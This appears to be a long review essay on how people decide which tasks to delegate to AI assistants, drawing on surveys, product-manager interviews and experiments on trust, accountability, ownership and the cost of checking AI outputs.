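Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. Within each task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

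These beliefs affected what people delegated. In a model that included both beliefs, the odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher when a person's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in themselves was 10 points higher. So a task can seem suitable for delegation because the AI did well at a different one. For example, a teacher who is pleased with her chatbot's quiz questions may expect it to grade well too.

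The researchers treat this carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since the same assistant did all three tasks, and a person who doesn't know how much its accuracy varies has some reason to take good work on one as a sign of general competence. But participants were slow to unlearn this impression, even though they saw the right answer after every round. The teacher will rarely get such clear feedback, so her first impression could last much longer.

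### Why measured risk predicts so little

In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, a task's importance for people's own well-being or identity did not predict how much automation they wanted, and neither did its importance for people they cared about. Privacy concerns did not predict it either (coefficient 0.003), although they were highest in emotional support and personal finance. The lower desire for automation in health and emotional support could still be a response to stakes, which some people mention outright. One respondent would let AI adjust a health routine on its own, "but I want to approve and review major changes".

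Risk may appear to matter little because its effect is already counted under trust. Someone who imagines an AI giving bad advice to a person in distress may trust it less, and a statistical model that already includes trust then has little left for risk to explain. Trust in AI was indeed lowest in mental health. This could explain some of the result, but not the 2019 survey, where risk was weakly correlated even without controlling for trust. Lubars and Tan also found, to their surprise, that their measures of risk and trust were only weakly related.

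Small samples only partly explain the weak link between risk and delegation. One survey had fewer than 60 answers per scenario and the other about five per task, so neither can reliably show that people would delegate one particular task more than another. But the estimates for risk pool all the tasks, and in the newer survey they are fairly precise. Even at the end of the margin of error where risk matters most, someone who thought a task affected the people she cared about "a great deal" would want only about a quarter of a point less automation than someone who thought it did not affect them at all. The same difference in trust goes with a difference of almost two points in the automation people want.

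A bigger problem is that Wheeler and colleagues gave each area of life its own baseline, so their model compares people who were considering similar tasks. Within emotional support, those who thought a task more important did not want noticeably less automation. But because the baselines already account for differences between areas, the model cannot show whether people are wary of automating emotional support as a whole because the stakes are high. Even so, stakes alone are unlikely to explain the ranking of the areas, since people wanted slightly less automation in creative work than in personal finance, where mistakes usually cost more.

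The questions also measure stakes imperfectly. Keeping a journal may matter greatly to someone's well-being, but an AI that suggests a dull topic does little harm. Shao and colleagues asked about "dealing with uncertainty or making high-stake decisions" in a single question, although a task can involve one without the other. The 2019 survey had the best wording, because respondents were asked whether failure would have a substantial negative impact on their life or the lives of others. It also found little, so better questions alone may not solve the puzzle.

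A more basic difficulty is that high stakes can be a reason to delegate. Mistakes are harmful whoever makes them, and what should matter to a careful person is the extra harm she expects from using the AI:

(AI's chance of error − her own chance of error) × harm from an error

Suppose a father has to read a medicine leaflet in a language he half understands. He thinks he would misread the dose one time in five and the AI one time in fifty. Because he expects fewer errors from the AI, the more harmful a wrong dose would be, the stronger his reason to use it. A pharmacist who is fluent in the language might expect more errors from the AI, so higher stakes would be a stronger reason not to use it. If a survey included equal numbers of both, these effects could cancel out, and stakes would appear to have no effect on average even though they mattered to everyone.

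To detect this, researchers would have to test whether trust matters more when the stakes are higher. Lubars and Tan originally expected something close to this, but they had too little data to examine how the factors combined. The newer survey does not test it in its model either.

People may also respond to risk by supervising the AI more closely, without giving it less to do. In the 2019 survey, the need for an explanation was more closely related to risk than the other parts of trust were, but it was unrelated to how much AI involvement people wanted. One would expect this if people were willing to delegate risky tasks but wanted to understand the results. If so, asking people how much of a task AI should do would miss much of the effect of stakes.

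### Wanting help and keeping the last word

Wheeler and colleagues argue that their respondents prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI carries out much of a task and the person keeps authority over the important decisions. They base this partly on 2,156 written answers about how the AI should perform a task. Of these, 66.2% asked for help, suggestions or other support, and 48.0% asked the AI to do the task or take an action itself. A quarter asked for both.

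These answers show that many people want help, but they are weaker evidence that people want to keep the final judgement. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved a review, an approval or the final decision. Even if all of these conditions came with requests for the AI to act by itself, more than four in five of those requests would have had no such condition.

However, the 8.8% is a minimum for the share of people who want to decide for themselves, because many had no need to say so. Someone who asks for coping strategies keeps the decision automatically, since a suggestion has no effect until she follows it. Nine in ten answers about coping strategies asked for this kind of support. The researchers also put the question only to people who wanted AI to do at least some of the task, which left out those who would have kept all of it.

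The silence is harder to interpret when the AI would take an action. In three-quarters of the answers about scheduling appointments, people asked the AI to do the work itself, and an agent that does so could confirm a bad time before anyone noticed. Some of these people may not have minded that risk, since moving an appointment is easy. Others may have assumed the agent would ask first.

The ratings support a milder version of the claim, that most people want a person to be involved. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases, and on average they wanted the AI's leading role in a team to be between "a little" and "a moderate amount". They also trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI alone. The survey does not show how many would insist on approving the result.

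### Differences between people

Knowing the task tells you little about how much of it a given person would delegate. Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained about 5% of the variation in workers' automation preferences, after accounting for demographics, experience and attitudes to AI. The figure rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had picked tasks on which workers agreed with each other and whose average preference was far from the overall average. That selection would almost inevitably raise the figure.

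Age may account for one of the larger differences in what people would delegate to AI. In September 2026, Change Holdings published a survey of 1,104 employees and executives in Japan on how people and AI should divide 13 kinds of work (reported by the news site @IT, 2026). Among people in their twenties, 59.1% thought that AI could take the lead in making final decisions, compared with 12.1% of those in their fifties. Those in their twenties were also the most worried about losing their jobs to AI. American workers, by contrast, had less desire to automate the tasks that made them worry more about job loss.

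The survey's "AI-led" category combines three answers, and in two of them a person still checks the AI's work or makes the final judgement. The figures on final decisions therefore do not mean that most young workers would let AI decide alone. It is unclear what respondents meant by those two answers when the task was itself a final decision, but they may have pictured an AI that recommends an option and a manager who approves it.

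Across all ages, respondents were less willing to let AI lead on working out what the problem was (25.3% would) than on making final decisions (33.5%).

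## Splitting a task between AI and the person who answers for it

The Japanese respondents rated working out the problem and making the final decision as separate kinds of work, but the two are often steps in a single task. A person can give some steps to AI and keep others, and which ones she keeps affects how much of the decision she still makes herself.

### One decision in four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A system can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. The model is more than twenty years older than today's chatbots, but it still helps to show how a person and an AI divide a task.

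Suppose a product manager, whose job is to decide what a piece of software should do, is thinking about removing the printing feature from a calendar app. She could share the decision with a chatbot like this:

| Stage | What the AI produces | What the product manager settles |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Usage figures and two years of customer messages about printing | Which records to search, and which customers to phone as well |
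| Analysing it | A summary of the complaints and an estimate of how many customers print | Whether a hospital that prints its staff rotas counts for more than occasional users |
| Choosing | A list of options, with the drawbacks of each | Which option to take |
| Acting | A draft announcement and instructions for the engineers | What the final versions say and when they go out |

She picks the option herself, but she has decisions to make at every other stage too. If the hospital always phones and the chatbot searched only written messages, the summary will leave out the hospital, and she may make a sensible choice from the wrong facts. Each output affects the next step once she uses it, so she has to accept, change or reject several outputs before she picks an option.

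Drafting is hard to place in the model. The announcement seems to belong to the last stage, because she has already chosen. But if she asks for a draft before thinking about how much notice customers should get, the chatbot may well put in "30 days", which becomes the company's policy unless she notices it. When she asks for a document, she can hand over small decisions without realizing it.

Other parts are easier to separate. If the company has a template for announcements, she can ask the chatbot to follow it and then check the draft against it herself. This is standard-anchored delegation, which means handing over part of a task when a standard outside the model defines a correct output and the person can apply that standard. Teachers divide some of their lesson planning in a similar way.

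Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add coordination work. The product manager now reads fewer complaints, but she has to judge a summary of complaints she hasn't read.

### What product managers hand over and keep

Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, studied how product managers divide work between themselves and generative AI. Between April and June 2025 they emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one Microsoft division, and 885 (17%) completed it. Of these, 731 also shared data such as their job titles and how often they used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The researchers interviewed 15 respondents for about half an hour each, choosing people who differed in location, seniority and use of AI.

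Among the product managers who did not supervise anyone, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily. These answers correlated only moderately with the Copilot logs (0.37), perhaps partly because people also used other tools. The most common use was drafting or refining documents (73%), followed by summarising them (52%), brainstorming (35%) and writing emails (33%). Fewer used AI for user research or data analysis (22%), or for prototypes and code (12%).

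Those who did supervise others mostly described using AI for performance reviews, which can affect someone's pay or career. One had it look for patterns in colleagues' comments about an employee, and another had it reword feedback to get the tone right. Another used it to compare an employee's work with the agreed priorities, to guard against personal bias. In each case, the manager presumably still decided what the review said.

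The percentages cover only what product managers used AI for, so it is harder to say what they kept for themselves. The evidence on that comes from interviews and written answers, which the researchers analysed mainly for themes. They conclude that people readily delegated meeting summaries and formatting but hesitated over work for which they felt more accountable, such as specifications, which set out what a product must do. One respondent wanted AI to handle reminders and status updates and to leave specifications and strategy alone. Another, asked for an example of AI saving time, described using it to turn brainstorming notes into requirements for a specification. That person had probably done much of the thinking before opening the chatbot, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. A label such as "writing specifications" is too broad to show which parts of the work either of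 them would delegate.

Ulloa and colleagues group the reasons for these choices under identity, accountability, and personal and social dynamics. The last group includes how people feel about using AI and what they expect others to think of it. One respondent with "anti-AI" teammates felt discouraged from using it, and another's team still had to write up meeting notes by hand because its leaders preferred them that way. However, about a quarter of managers reported that leaders were pushing adoption, and one respondent felt there was "no choice but to use GenAI at work". Some choices that look like personal judgements about a task may therefore be responses to a boss. All the researchers had Microsoft affiliations and the company sells AI tools, so people elsewhere might well divide work with AI differently.

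### Accountability and who does the work

The study takes its subtitle from a respondent who said that AI can support decisions but "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Another respondent's reason was that a person who makes a serious enough mistake can go to jail, whereas an AI "doesn't care". If a company blamed its software for a bad decision, customers would have nobody to hold responsible.

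This view settles who must answer for the result but leaves open who should do the work. One product manager who used to write a newsletter now has AI write it. The product manager explained that the AI is "now responsible but I am still accountable", because the newsletter goes out under the product manager's name and any mistakes reflect badly on them. Ulloa and colleagues borrow a definition of delegation that includes transferring responsibility for the outcome. That definition fits the newsletter poorly, as it did the teacher's comments.

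Others were reluctant to delegate to AI because they were accountable for the result. One respondent, whose job involves serious consequences if incorrect information gets out, could not trust AI outputs without a quick way to validate them. The decision to delegate therefore depends as much on how quickly outputs can be checked as on accountability.

Sometimes one person delegates a task to AI and another has to check the result. One respondent described colleagues who had "very clearly used GenAI without revising" and left the respondent with a lot of work to improve their contributions. The colleagues probably saved time by passing the final judgement to someone who had not chosen to use AI for the task.

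### Why people keep a part

People may keep part of a task because they must answer for the result, the work is part of who they are, or they have information the AI lacks. These reasons often occur together, but they call for different ways of dividing the work.

The product manager may have to explain her decision about printing, which is a better reason to make it herself than the risk of blame. She will be blamed for a bad decision whether the mistake was hers or the chatbot's, so if she cared only about avoiding mistakes, she should use whichever of them makes fewer. But when the hospital asks why it can no longer print its rotas, saying that the chatbot recommended it won't be an adequate explanation. She could let AI write the announcement and collect the figures, but she needs to understand the reasons well enough to defend them.

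When a task is part of someone's professional identity, the quality of AI's output may hardly matter to whether they delegate it. A former journalist in the Microsoft study refused to dilute their own voice with AI, and acknowledged that AI therefore did not make them faster or more effective. An interviewee took pride in writing as a craft and felt that text written by AI would no longer be "my words".

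An experiment with comic authors suggests that people may not know how much of themselves they want to put into a task until they have handed some of it over. In *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 16 comic authors developed a story, designed its main character and drew that character. They used ChatGPT for the first two steps and Midjourney, an image generator, for the drawing. After each step they described how they had used the AI and how much they would delegate in future. In 23 of the 48 cases they wanted to delegate less than they just had, and in five they wanted to delegate more.

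Ten of the authors mentioned a loss of agency. One found the process convenient but uncomfortable, and wondered, "Do I even need to do anything?" Ten found the outputs unoriginal, and 13 complained about how much work it took to get the result they wanted. The authors used ChatGPT 3.5 and had only 10 to 15 minutes for each step, so a better model and more practice might resolve those last two complaints. These changes would not obviously help someone who missed doing the thinking, and a model that required even less input might make that loss worse.

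The Microsoft study does not treat knowledge the AI lacks as a separate reason. Weiss (2026) argues in *Human-AI Collaboration* that it is one, based on theory rather than new data. Experts have tacit knowledge, which they gain through experience and cannot fully put into words, and Weiss argues that judgement is the hardest part of it to write into a prompt. He suggests giving the AI small instructions, comparing its answers with one's own judgement, and delegating larger parts of the task once the instructions work. Because delegation also reduces oversight, he recommends still reviewing at least a sample of the results.

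The AI lacks some knowledge only because nobody has told it. If a salesperson promised the hospital over the phone that printing would stay, the product manager can type that into the chat. After ten years of dealing with customers, she also has a sense of which ones will leave when they threaten to, but that is much harder to put into words. Adding the promise would let her delegate more of the analysis, but she would still have reason to make the choice herself.

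One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would change the person's mind. An easy, reliable check might be enough for someone who worries about answering for mistakes, and better instructions might be enough for someone who knew things the AI didn't, but neither would do much to persuade the former journalist.

### Whether the person or the AI writes first

People who share a writing task with AI also have to decide whether they or the AI will write the first draft. Henkenjohann and Trenz (2024), in *Challenges in Collaboration with Generative AI*, compared the two orders in a lab-in-the-field experiment, which uses laboratory controls in a more natural setting. Some participants revised an AI draft, others wrote a draft for the AI to improve, and a control group worked alone. Working with AI raised the quality of the result but lowered people's sense of responsibility for it.

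The researchers conclude that the order of work is crucial. But their main result comes from comparing work with AI to work without it, so it does not establish that one order preserves responsibility better than the other. They described the study as research in progress, and no later version seems to have appeared.

Whether a person writes before or after the AI probably still matters. Someone who writes first has to decide what she wants to say before she sees the AI's version, and can notice if the AI changes her meaning. If she starts from an AI draft, she sees its structure and emphasis first, and may correct the sentences without asking whether the text should make a different point. Most writing requests in OpenAI's data started from text the user supplied.

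The closest evidence comes from *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), which had people develop ideas with a language model and compared human-led with model-led work. Quality improved in both cases, but the ideas became less varied and people felt less ownership of them only when the model led. Leading is not the same as writing the first draft, because someone can write first and then let the AI take over. Still, the result suggests that people can get better work from AI without giving up their sense of ownership.

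A weaker sense of ownership may explain why people feel less responsible for work done with AI. Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, had 138 people complete a writing task alone or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt that they had less control, had put less of themselves into the text and knew it less well. They also felt less ownership of it, which statistically accounted for the whole effect of AI on felt responsibility. The researchers assigned the use of AI but not the feeling of ownership, so something related to ownership could explain part of the effect. Mayer, Schlögl and Castello (2026), in *Generative Ai In Knowledge Work*, also report lower felt responsibility among knowledge workers who used AI, along with inflated confidence in the quality of their work, but they call these pre-study findings initial.

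People may be slightly less likely to contribute their own ideas if they believe the existing ones came from AI. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands rated three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half believed a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half believed AI software had. All of them could then suggest a slogan of their own, and 26% did. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower among those who thought the slogans came from AI. That group also found the task very slightly less meaningful. None of the participants worked with an AI or had to answer for the campaign, so this is only indirect evidence about someone editing an AI draft at work.

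People are still accountable for a text when they feel less responsible for it. The product manager will still have to deal with an angry hospital, even if she felt while editing that the announcement was mostly the chatbot's. If that feeling makes her read less carefully, she will be answering for a text that nobody has fully thought through.

### Bringing personal decisions to AI

Many product managers in the Microsoft study wanted AI to take routine work and leave the important thinking to them. Some heavy users of AI do not divide tasks that way. In *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) looked for people who use language models for both work and personal decisions. In a screening survey, they asked 78 people which of 22 tasks they had done with a language model, such as choosing a recipe, picking courses or dealing with a conflict. Seven had done at least 13 of the tasks, with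 a balance of intuitive and analytical ones, and the researchers interviewed each of them for an hour.

Before speaking in settings like classes or meetings, six of the seven checked with AI to make sure their planned remarks were appropriate. Five asked about conflicts and relationships. One student had ChatGPT interpret her boyfriend's text messages and help her write replies. She and others preferred it to human advisers because they felt less judged. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people wanted the least automation in emotional support. The seven were chosen because they were unusual, so they do not show that the survey was wrong, and someone can ask for advice about a relationship without wanting to automate any of it.

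Participants often already had a preference and wanted reassurance. One student asked ChatGPT about a purchase she suspected was impulsive, expecting it to talk her out of buying, and she did not buy. Another participant consulted AI about impulse purchases instead of his friends because he expected it to agree with him.

In other cases they handed over the whole task. A doctoral student delegated his course assignments to save energy for his research, and accepted that the results might be worse. An undergraduate let AI plan his travel but chose his own laptop, because he enjoyed electronics. The researchers say that participants did not blindly adopt AI outputs, but also report that in these cases people followed the suggestions without looking for more information or analysing them further. These participants seem to have decided carefully which tasks deserved their attention, but not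 to have checked the output.

The doctoral student's case also fits poorly with the idea that people keep the tasks they must answer for. He presumably had to answer for his assignments, but he delegated them because he cared more about something else.

### When asking for advice gives part of a decision away

In the four-stage model, advice can cover the analysis and much of the choosing, though the person who asks for it can always say that the decision was hers. Someone who chooses freely from three options the AI suggested has still delegated the choice of what to leave out. One heavy user worried that decisions might be confined to the AI's suggestions, leaving out other options that were just as good.

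How much the product manager delegates depends on what she asks. If she asks how many customers print each month, she delegates fact-finding. If she asks what to do about printing, she may also let the chatbot set the options and the criteria for choosing between them. She delegates less when she asks it to criticise a choice she has already made, because she has worked out her own reasons and can compare them with the criticism. Even then, an AI suggestion can influence her final decision.

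AI advice can also give a person more to consider when making a decision. One of the heavy users described an old conflict with his academic adviser to ChatGPT. ChatGPT supported some of his complaints but also noted that his confrontational response went against conservative norms in Korean universities, which he had not expected to hear. He still had to decide what to make of that. Another heavy user has the AI ask him questions before he starts a task, and he answers them himself.

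The student who had avoided the impulse purchase gave the clearest example of handing over a decision. When she struggled to choose courses or housing, she sometimes delegated the entire decision to ChatGPT. She also limited which suggestions she would follow, because it felt as if "her boundaries were being invaded". "I should be responsible," she said, and she would be the one living in the flat, but living with the result did not by itself mean she had made the choice.

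## How the cost of checking decides what is checked

Someone who receives an AI output can accept it, check it first, or set it aside and do the work herself. The sensible choice depends a good deal on how long a check takes and how reliably it finds mistakes. The product manager at Microsoft who could not trust AI outputs without a quick way to validate them was reasoning this way.

### What each option costs

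Suppose a teacher measures everything in minutes, including the harm a mistake would do.

- *p* is the chance that the AI's output is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if she uses a wrong output, which stands for the stakes.
- *c* is the cost of checking the output.
- *d* is the chance that her check catches an error when there is one.
- *h* is the cost of doing the work herself.
- *q* is the chance that she gets it wrong herself.

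| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the output | *pL* |
| Check it | *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* |
| Do the work herself | *h* + *qL* |

If she accepts the output, she spends no time on it but suffers the loss whenever the AI is wrong. If she checks, she always spends *c*, and she still suffers the loss when her check misses an error. An output is easy to verify when *c* is low and *d* is high.

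This simplification ignores the cost of repairing a mistake she finds, and it assumes that a check never leads her to reject a correct output. The numbers in the three cases below are invented for illustration. The lowest-cost option is in bold.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *c* | *d* | *h* | *q* | Accept | Check | Do it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summary | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | **1** | 5.1 | 20 |
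| Essay mark, no usable standard | 0.2 | 200 | 12 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.1 | 40 | 44 | **35** |
| Essay mark, clear rubric | 0.2 | 200 | 6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.1 | 40 | **10** | 35 |

Someone might ask an AI to summarize a staff meeting she missed. A mistake would waste ten minutes and happens one time in ten, so she would lose one minute on average by not checking. Checking would take five minutes, so she should use the summary unchecked.

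In the second case, the AI proposes a mark for an essay and she has no usable standard to compare it with. She can only read the essay and judge whether the mark seems fair, which takes almost as long as marking it and catches one error in five. Checking is the worst of the three options here, and she should mark the essay herself.

With a clear rubric that spells out what earns each mark, she can check a mark in six minutes and catch nine errors in ten, so the AI should now draft the mark and she should check it, which is standard-anchored delegation. The rubric would probably make her own marking more accurate too, but even if she never made a mistake, the total would still be 15 minutes for marking the essay herself, compared with 10 for checking the AI's mark.

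The rubric helps her check faster and catch a larger share of the errors, and the second improvement matters more. If the rubric only halved the checking time, checking would come to 38 minutes and she would still mark the essay herself. If it only helped her catch more errors, checking would come to 16 minutes and would clearly be the best option.

Checking is worthwhile whenever *c* is smaller than *p* × *d* × *L*, the average loss that a check prevents. For the routine summary, that loss is less than a minute, and checking becomes worthwhile only when a mistake would cause a loss of more than about 56 minutes. A teacher could therefore reasonably skim a summary of a pupil's file before a parents' evening but check the same summary carefully before recommending that the pupil repeat the year.

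Including the time spent correcting errors would not change these conclusions. If the teacher with the rubric had to re-mark the whole essay every time she caught an error, and sometimes got that wrong too, the average loss with checking would be about 16 minutes instead of 10. A bigger weakness is that she doesn't know most of these numbers. She has to guess how often the AI is wrong, and she may not notice when her checks miss errors. The loss from a wrong mark also falls mainly on the pupil, so she may count it as less than 200 minutes.

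### The maze experiments

People may behave roughly as if they had weighed the effort of checking against its benefit, even though nobody calculates this before reading an email draft. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with a total of 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023).

Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Without an explanation, the only way to check a suggestion was to solve the maze, so checking took about as much effort as doing the work. Some participants also saw an explanation showing the AI's route from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could find the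 mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

The table shows how overreliance differed between conditions. The figures are estimates from statistical models, not percentage points. A positive number means more overreliance in the first condition, and an interval that includes zero means no clear difference.

| What changed | Maze | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
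|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | – | Medium maze against easy maze, no explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Explanation | Easy | None against highlighted route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Explanation | Medium | None against highlighted route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Explanation | Hard | None against highlighted route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Explanation difficulty | Medium | Written route against highlighted route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
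| Explanation difficulty | Hard | Written route against highlighted route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Reward | Hard | Bonus of $0.01 against $0.50 per correct maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

Most of these results fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would lose by being wrong. People accepted more wrong answers when the maze was harder to solve. A highlighted route made little difference in the easy maze (10 by 10 squares), which people could solve quickly anyway, but clearly helped in the hard one (50 by 50). A written route ("left, up, right…") contained the same information, but people had to trace it onto the maze step by step, and it did no better than no explanation. With the larger bonus, people had more to lose by being wrong, and they accepted fewer wrong answers.

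In one version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue to mark the mistake. The 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The researchers conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong. But a real system that could mark its own mistakes could presumably correct them instead.

The last experiment measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a similar maze with an explanation, for fewer credits. The researchers raised or lowered the second payment after each choice until they could estimate how much the explanation was worth to the participant. On average, participants would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written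 one.

This is good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, at least in a task with one right answer and little at stake. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that people make a strategic choice, because a person might simply give up on a tedious maze. The theory is also rather hard to disprove. The researchers had predicted that the highlighted route would help in the medium maze, and when it didn't, they suggested that the maze was not hard enough. They had earlier abandoned two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, because the effects seemed small, and concluded that the hard version had been too easy. They may well be right, since many participants said they had just skimmed the text, but almost any result that shows no difference could be explained this way.

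People can also consider the time and effort a tool requires and still misjudge them. Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *To Use or Not to Use*, had 508 people colour in grids, either by hand or with a simulated AI tool that made them wait and left mistakes for them to fix. This task includes the repair work that the simple formula leaves out. People chose well when the tool was fast and accurate or slow and inaccurate. When it was fast but made many mistakes, they used it too often and lost time correcting its work. When its speed and accuracy were both moderate, they tended to be too impatient to use it, although it would have saved them time. They made these errors despite having information about the tool's performance. The wait may be easier to picture than the repairs because it comes first and has an obvious end.

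### When sources and explanations help

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a person decide only as far as it lets her verify the AI's answer. By this standard, it doesn't matter much whether the explanation is clear or describes how the AI reached its answer. The highlighted route in the maze helped because people could see whether it crossed a wall. If a chatbot explains that an essay earned a B for its "confident structure", the teacher may understand the reason, but she still has to read the essay to check whether it is true.

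Experiments with language models mostly support this argument. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of people who received plausible but false answers. In one question-answering experiment they discuss, participants relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies, whereas explanations could increase their reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated answers with explanations more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

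However, a source makes checking easier only for someone who opens it. Nearly all the studies in the review measured whether people relied on an answer, but fewer recorded whether they checked it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded both in *The Decision to Verify*. In their experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that linked to its sources and was wrong half the time. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

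Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page outside the AI tools for every question, and 63 never opened one. Clicking a link in the chatbot's answer was the easiest way to check it, but these links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited. A web search button next to the chatbot may have drawn people away from the links.

The checks people made were not very effective. Opening more web pages did not predict more correct answers. Using other AI tools predicted higher accuracy overall, but the clear benefit came when the chatbot was already right. When the chatbot was wrong, neither kind of checking made a significant difference.

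The choice of questions probably explains part of this. The researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone who hurriedly searches for the deadliest animal may find plenty of pages about mosquitoes and feel reassured. Checking took little effort here but was unlikely to catch the error, because the web and the chatbot tended to be wrong in the same way. Checking may catch more errors on ordinary questions.

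General warnings do not make checking easier or better. According to Blanchard and colleagues, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail worked better and helped people spot errors in three kinds of task. The effort of checking may explain the difference. A general warning might make the teacher slightly more suspicious of every output, including the hundreds that are fine, whereas a specific one helps her find the few that are worth five minutes of checking. Some designs instead make it less convenient to accept an answer without thinking first.

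### Code, citations, summaries and open judgements

Different outputs allow very different checks. For each type in the table, the quick check finds some errors and reliably misses others.

| Output | Quick check | What it can miss | Fuller check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Run it | Wrong results that produce no error message | Try cases with known answers and read the code |
| Citation | Find out whether the work exists | A real work that doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant passage |
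| Summary | Look up its statements in the source | Something important that it leaves out | Read the source |
| Open judgement | Ask whether it seems reasonable | A plausible judgement that she would not have made herself | Form her own judgement |

Running code is one of the best quick checks, because the computer does the work and many faults make the program stop. But a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the teacher has AI write a script that averages her pupils' marks, and the script counts a missed test as zero. It runs, but a pupil who was ill for a month appears to be failing. She would catch the fault if she tried the script on a pupil who had missed a test and whose average she already knew. If she had the same AI write this check, it might count the missed test as zero there too.

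Even mathematical proofs need some human checking. In *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on the use of AI in research, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out that software can confirm that a proof follows from a formal statement of a problem, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the problem the mathematicians meant.

Checking that a cited paper exists also takes little time. A student interviewed in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (Fan and Liu, 2026) had come across invented references and now asks the AI for a link to each paper, then checks that the paper exists. This catches invented papers but not real ones that say something other than what the AI claims. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that a cited paper does not support a claim until someone has read the paper and found the evidence there.

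People sometimes skip even a quick check when a great deal depends on it. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had made up. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and a false one can damage a client and a career, so checking is clearly worth the time. The lawyers may have thought the chance of an invented case was close to zero. If so, they misjudged *p*, and a quicker way to look up cases might not have helped.

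Summaries are harder to check because they can omit things. The teacher can confirm every statement in the summary of a pupil's file and still not learn that it leaves out a term of illness. To be sure nothing is missing, she has to read the file, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid. The 90% chance of catching an error in the first case above was therefore high for a five-minute check, although a lower figure would only strengthen the case for accepting that summary without checking it.

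She could make the summary easier to check by deciding beforehand what it must contain. If she asks for attendance, illnesses, test results and previous support, she can quickly notice a missing heading, and she knows which parts of the file to look at. This helps only with omissions she can anticipate. Summaries are hardest to check when the reader doesn't yet know what matters in the document, and not knowing this is probably one of the main reasons people ask for summaries.

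An open judgement, such as whether a comment will encourage a pupil or which customers matter most, may have no external standard to check the AI's output against. The best check is for the person to form their own view first and see whether the output matches it. They have then done the work themselves, so the AI saves them no time, though a second opinion can still be valuable.

Some people check an AI's answer by asking another AI. One student Fan and Liu interviewed treated agreement between different AI responses as a form of checking. This is quick and works for almost any output, but it doesn't catch mistakes the systems share, such as the popular answer about mosquitoes.

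### Who checks, and who thinks they do

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many people made the same choice every time about whether to check the chatbot's answer. If effort were all that mattered, the same person would have checked some answers and accepted others. Differences between people, rather than between questions, explained nearly all of the variation in who looked outside the chatbot. People were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

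People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were more likely to search the web for questions they thought were too hard for the chatbot, so they adjusted somewhat to the task. Both results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against how often they think the AI is wrong. But each correct answer earned only £0.10, so the many people who checked all six questions probably did so out of habit or because they thought the researchers expected it. Knowing that an extension was recording their browsing may have encouraged them. The researchers asked about trust after the task, so the experience of checking could have affected how much trust people reported.

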